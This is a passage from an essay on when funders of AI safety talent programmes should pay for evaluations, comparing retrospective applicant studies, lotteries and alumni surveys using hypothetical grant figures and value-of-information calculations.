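| Results arrive after | Money still unspent | Most the results can be worth |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | $8.75 million | $2.1 million |
| 6 months | $7.5 million | $1.8 million |
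| 18 months | $2.5 million | $0.6 million |

Following a new cohort therefore means waiting for fellows to find jobs or publish papers. A retrospective study mostly avoids this wait. People who applied in 2023 or 2024 have already had time to enter the field or do something else, so within a few months an evaluator could compare admitted applicants with those just below the cutoff. The study would not delay any cohort, though staff would need some time to prepare the records.

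However, the answer would be about older cohorts. If a programme has since become much more selective, or its applicants have gained better alternatives, its effect may have changed. An old result is still useful if the funder has no better estimate, but it should count for less than an equally good result about the current programme.

Short timelines also mean that a study can improve fewer future grants. A funder who has promised two years of money and can't withdraw it can use the results only for the renewal. Someone who expects transformative AI before then would see little point in the study. But anyone who thinks each cohort is unusually valuable should care more about giving the places and mentors to the right programme. If every dollar figure in the hypothetical grant doubled, the value of perfect information would double too.

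Kidd also doubts that the answer would change much, and this objection could be decisive on its own. If the funder would renew the grant whatever the study found, the study has no value for that decision. A funder can test this before paying for a study by writing down which results would lead it to cut, expand or redesign the programme.

### The outcome that nobody can observe

The calculations so far have assumed that a study could reveal whether the grant was worth $20 million or $4 million, but no study can do this for AI safety. The intended benefit is a lower risk of catastrophe, and a year without a catastrophe looks the same whether the risk was 2% or 1%. Even with decades of data, evaluators could not separate one fellowship's contribution from everything else that affects the risk.

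The Center for AI Safety measured research years rather than reductions in existential risk because converting one into the other would require strong assumptions, while evaluators can at least collect evidence about who does research and on what. But this measure assigns no value to the work of politicians, lobbyists or military leaders, so it cannot be used to compare a fellowship with a policy briefing unless someone decides how many research years the briefing is worth.

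An evaluation can be valuable even when the funder can't observe the final outcome. Suppose the hypothetical grant has a 60% chance of adding 20 people to the field and a 40% chance of adding 4. Each person's work is equally likely to be worth $2 million or nothing, and the funder will never find out which. The average value is $1 million per person, so making the grant now still has an expected net value of $3.6 million.

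If a study reveals the number of additional people, the funder makes the grant when the number is 20 and not when it is 4. This raises the expected net value to $6 million, so the study is worth $2.4 million, as before, even though the funder doesn't learn the value of those people's work. Knowing that as well would be worth another $3 million, but programme evaluation cannot provide it.

The example assumes that the number of people a programme adds is unrelated to the value of their work. A fellowship might add more people by accepting applicants who do worse research, or by placing fellows in jobs that speed up dangerous capabilities. A funder who counted additional people would then favour the wrong programme. Experts could rate samples of research without knowing which programme the researchers attended, but their ratings would be only another short-term surrogate for what the funder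 wants to know, and experts disagree about which research helps.

Not knowing the value of a researcher is a smaller problem when a funder compares similar programmes. If two fellowships train the same kind of researcher for the same kind of job, that value multiplies both results and doesn't affect the ranking. It matters much more when the funder compares either fellowship with a YouTube channel.

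### When a comparison is worth its cost

Whether to go beyond monitoring depends on how much money is still undecided, how likely the study is to be right and what it costs. For a funder with the same odds as before (60% good, 40% bad), the table uses invented costs and accuracies:

| Evidence | Cost | How often it is right | Undecided money needed to justify it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programme records and an alumni survey | $20,000 | 65% | No amount is enough |
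| Retrospective comparison of applicants | $150,000 | 80% | $2.1 million |
| Lottery for places | $1,000,000 | 90% | $6.4 million |

The records don't help here in deciding whether to make the grant, but they may still be well worth $20,000 to the organisers, who can use them to run the programme.

For the lottery to be the best choice, more than $6.4 million must still be undecided, because the retrospective comparison is available for less. The lottery costs $850,000 more than the comparison and gives an improvement from 80% to 90%, which is worth the money only if more than about $10 million is still undecided. The lottery's cost should include the evaluator's fee and the value of any good matches between mentors and fellows that the draw prevents.

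Undecided money is money the funder can still move once the results arrive. An 18-month lottery would rarely pay for itself on a single two-year grant of $10 million, because only a quarter of the money would be left when the lottery ended. It might be worthwhile if the funder also used the results to decide on later grants to similar programmes. Coefficient Giving's capacity-building team made over $150 million in grants in 2025, so a study that applied to a tenth of one year's grants would pass the $10 million threshold.

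Large grants can justify a study even when the funder is confident. Kairos received $50 million for two years of work. If such a grant had only a 10% chance of losing 60% of its value, as in the bad case above, perfect information before the first payment would be worth up to $3 million.

For a small bootcamp with $100,000 still undecided, a study that was right 80% of the time would be worth about $7,200. That would pay for roughly 140 hours of work at $50 an hour, enough to look up several hundred past applicants. But a bootcamp with 15 places a round probably has too few participants for a study to be right that often. It would do better to keep good records of everyone who applies and contribute them to a pooled study.

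Most of the benefit of a pooled study would go to other programmes and funders, so no single programme has much reason to pay for one. Christopher Clay, who tracked fellowship alumni, called the fellowships' counterfactual impact "The Golden Egg" and publicly asked for people to work on it. *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* found no evidence that anyone has. A funder that supports many of the programmes would gain more from the answer than any one of them, and could require its grantees to share applicant records.
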